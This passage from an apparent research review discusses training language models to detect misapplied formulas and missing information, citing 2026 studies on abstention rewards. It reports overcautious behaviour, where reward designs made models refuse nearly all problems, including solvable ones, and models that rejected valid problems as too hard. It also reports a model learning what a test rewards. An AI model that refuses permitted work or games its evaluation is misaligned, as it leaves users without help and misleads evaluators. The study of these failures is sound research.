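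A model may get better at both versions of a problem and worse at telling them apart because it has stopped choosing between formulas. The logarithmic formula for radiative forcing also works for small rises in CO2. For a rise from 280 to 285 ppm, it gives 0.095 W/m² and the linear formula gives 0.096. A model that always uses the logarithmic formula gets both versions right without having to identify where the linear one fails. It might even answer that "the standard treatment" holds in both, because the logarithmic formula has become its standard treatment. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish a model that chooses the right formula from one that uses the more general formula everywhere. A lower score for telling the versions apart would be less worrying in a model that always uses the general formula.

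The models' remaining mistakes suggest that this account is incomplete. After training on correct answers, 75% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to outside problems matched the familiar formula's value, up from 30%. Those figures cover different mechanisms, since the training had fixed some of them. But the share also rose by 20 points on mechanisms outside the training set, while training with random rewards produced no clear change. When the trained model failed, it used the familiar formula more often. These answers were also closer to the truth than the untrained model's, so a reader might find them more believable.

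Learning to judge when a formula fails doesn't teach a model the correct one. Across five combinations of reward and starting point, including the one that rewarded verdicts, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the outside versions of new mechanisms rose by only 2 to 9 points. A model trained this way might be better at reviewing formulas than at using them.

### The same trade-off with incomplete problems

Problems with missing information give a similar result. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary fact from reasoning problems or made it vague. Their scoring gives the most credit for asking for the missing fact, less for a formula that leaves the unknown as a variable, less still for a plain refusal, and the least for inventing a value without saying so.

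Training Qwen3-14B only on complete problems raised its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition from 43% to 69% but lowered its score on incomplete problems from 29 to 5. Rewarding the preferred responses to incomplete problems raised that score to 57, and competition accuracy was 70%. However, accuracy on easy word problems was lower, at 91%, compared with 95% after training on complete problems alone.

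Llama 3.1 8B's score rose slightly after answer-only training, from 3 to 6, so the harm is not universal. The harm also depends on the measure. On an outside set of unanswerable problems, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 34 to 9 on this scale, but a simpler score for declining to answer barely changed, from 73 to 74. The model may have become less helpful about what was missing without becoming less willing to decline. Tong and colleagues also used the same categories for the reward and the test, so the jump to 57 partly reflects the model learning what the test rewards.

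*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise finds that training for reasoning makes models worse at declining to answer, partly because they keep reasoning after they have identified the missing information. Gu and colleagues found that their Qwen3 model noticed missing information more often than it acted on it. They tried to fix this by requiring the model to begin with a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable", and to stop and decline if the verdict is "unanswerable". One part of the reward checks that the final response agrees with the verdict. Another adds a point for declining an unanswerable problem and subtracts one for declining an answerable problem.

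After this training, the model declined nearly every time it had detected missing information, partly because the format forbids solving the problem after a negative verdict. Even so, the training directly remedies the problem of models declaring a method invalid and then using it. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this is one of the larger training experiments on the problem. A scientist with a sound question and an unsuitable formula would need more than a refusal, since the right response is usually to find a suitable formula.

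### When the reward produces false alarms

A badly chosen reward can teach a model to reject everything. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment with a 1.5B model and school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is zero when λ = p/(1 − p). The model was right 70.1% of the time, so with a penalty above about 2.34, always saying "I don't know" would earn more on average than always answering.

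At a quarter of that penalty, the trained model declined only 1 to 3% of new problems. At four times the penalty, about 9.4 points, it declined at least 99%, including every problem that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. Declining those was a mistake even at that penalty, because answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds about 90%. The model had learned to decline in general instead of judging each problem. Yang and Wang saw a milder version of this in Haiku 5.5, which rejected most of the valid beam problems when they only described a nine-point penalty in the prompt.

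Even a small reward for refusing can teach a model to refuse almost every time. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained agents that search for information, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led one model to refuse 99.9% of the time. This probably happened because the training scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and earn 0, and the eighth is a refusal that earns 0.05, dividing by the standard deviation gives the refusal a score of 2.47. A correct answer that earned 1 would get the same score in its place. The refusal scores lower than a correct answer only when both appear in the same group, and a weak model seldom answers correctly.

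Matched pairs help with training for the same reason they help with testing. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on solvable and unsolvable versions of puzzles and mathematics problems. The model earned a point for correctly calling a problem unsolvable and lost half a point for calling a solvable one unsolvable. Its detection rate for unsolvable problems rose from 39% to 88%, and its accuracy on solvable problems rose from 43% to 69%. When the researchers kept the penalty but removed the unsolvable problems, models stopped declining to answer altogether.

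The gains varied widely, however. Detection rose from 17% to 99% on a number puzzle that a program can generate endlessly, but only from 15% to 40% in competition mathematics. A scientific problem written by a person is probably more like a competition problem.

A model can also learn to object without understanding the flaw. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) addressed this by splitting the reward for an unanswerable question. Their 3B model received 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had also identified what was missing. It lost a full point for declining an answerable question. A similar reward for misapplied methods could require the model to name the assumption that fails, which would make its objection much easier for a researcher to check.

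A model should also base its objections on flaws in the problem, not on its own ability to solve it. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) trains small models with a prompt that allows the answer "INVALID" only for flawed questions, and never just because a question is hard. The open model that rejected valid beam problems because the arithmetic was difficult would have failed this standard.

### Beyond the training templates

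Ran and colleagues tested their trained models on new numbers, but the training and test problems for each mechanism came from the same template. A model could therefore learn to recognise the template's wording along with the physics, and this might be a serious problem. One template covers the usual formula for the buoyancy of cloudy air, which ignores the weight of the water the air carries. Every model trained on this template solved all of its outside problems, but only 1 of 22 trained models solved a textbook-style thunderstorm problem that requires correcting for the same weight.

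That is a single case, and the broader evidence doesn't settle the question. Models trained with worked examples solved 19% of the 46 textbook traps, compared with 15% for models trained the same way without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of those traps involve other formulas, so they are a poor test of whether the examples helped the models on new problems. Independently written problems about the same mechanisms would be a better test, but nobody has run it yet.

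Training on problems with missing facts has a similar weakness. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trains models to stop and ask for a missing fact, which the training environment then supplies correctly. The paper acknowledges that real users may not know the answer, and that deleting a condition from a mathematics problem covers only a narrow range of what can be missing. That range does not include the case of the doctor with ten patients, whose spreadsheet was complete.

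The other large gap is that only small models were trained. Fisher-R1 has 7 or 14 billion parameters, and the trained atmospheric models have 8 or 9 billion. Even at that size, Ran and colleagues needed 5,752 hours of specialised-chip time for their 68 reinforcement learning runs. They tested frontier models but did not train any, and those models already solve nearly all of the textbook traps with thinking turned on. It is therefore unclear whether rewarding answers would also weaken the judgement of a much stronger model that reasons before it answers.

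Developers do train larger models in a related skill, checking proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large open model, learned to write and check olympiad proofs. Of the 414,890 examples in its supervised fine-tuning, 236,360 (57%) were checks of a proof's validity. Looking for a gap in a proof resembles looking for an assumption that fails, and such training might well help with both. But a proof normally states its assumptions, and when a model misapplies a method, the assumption that fails is often one that nobody wrote down.
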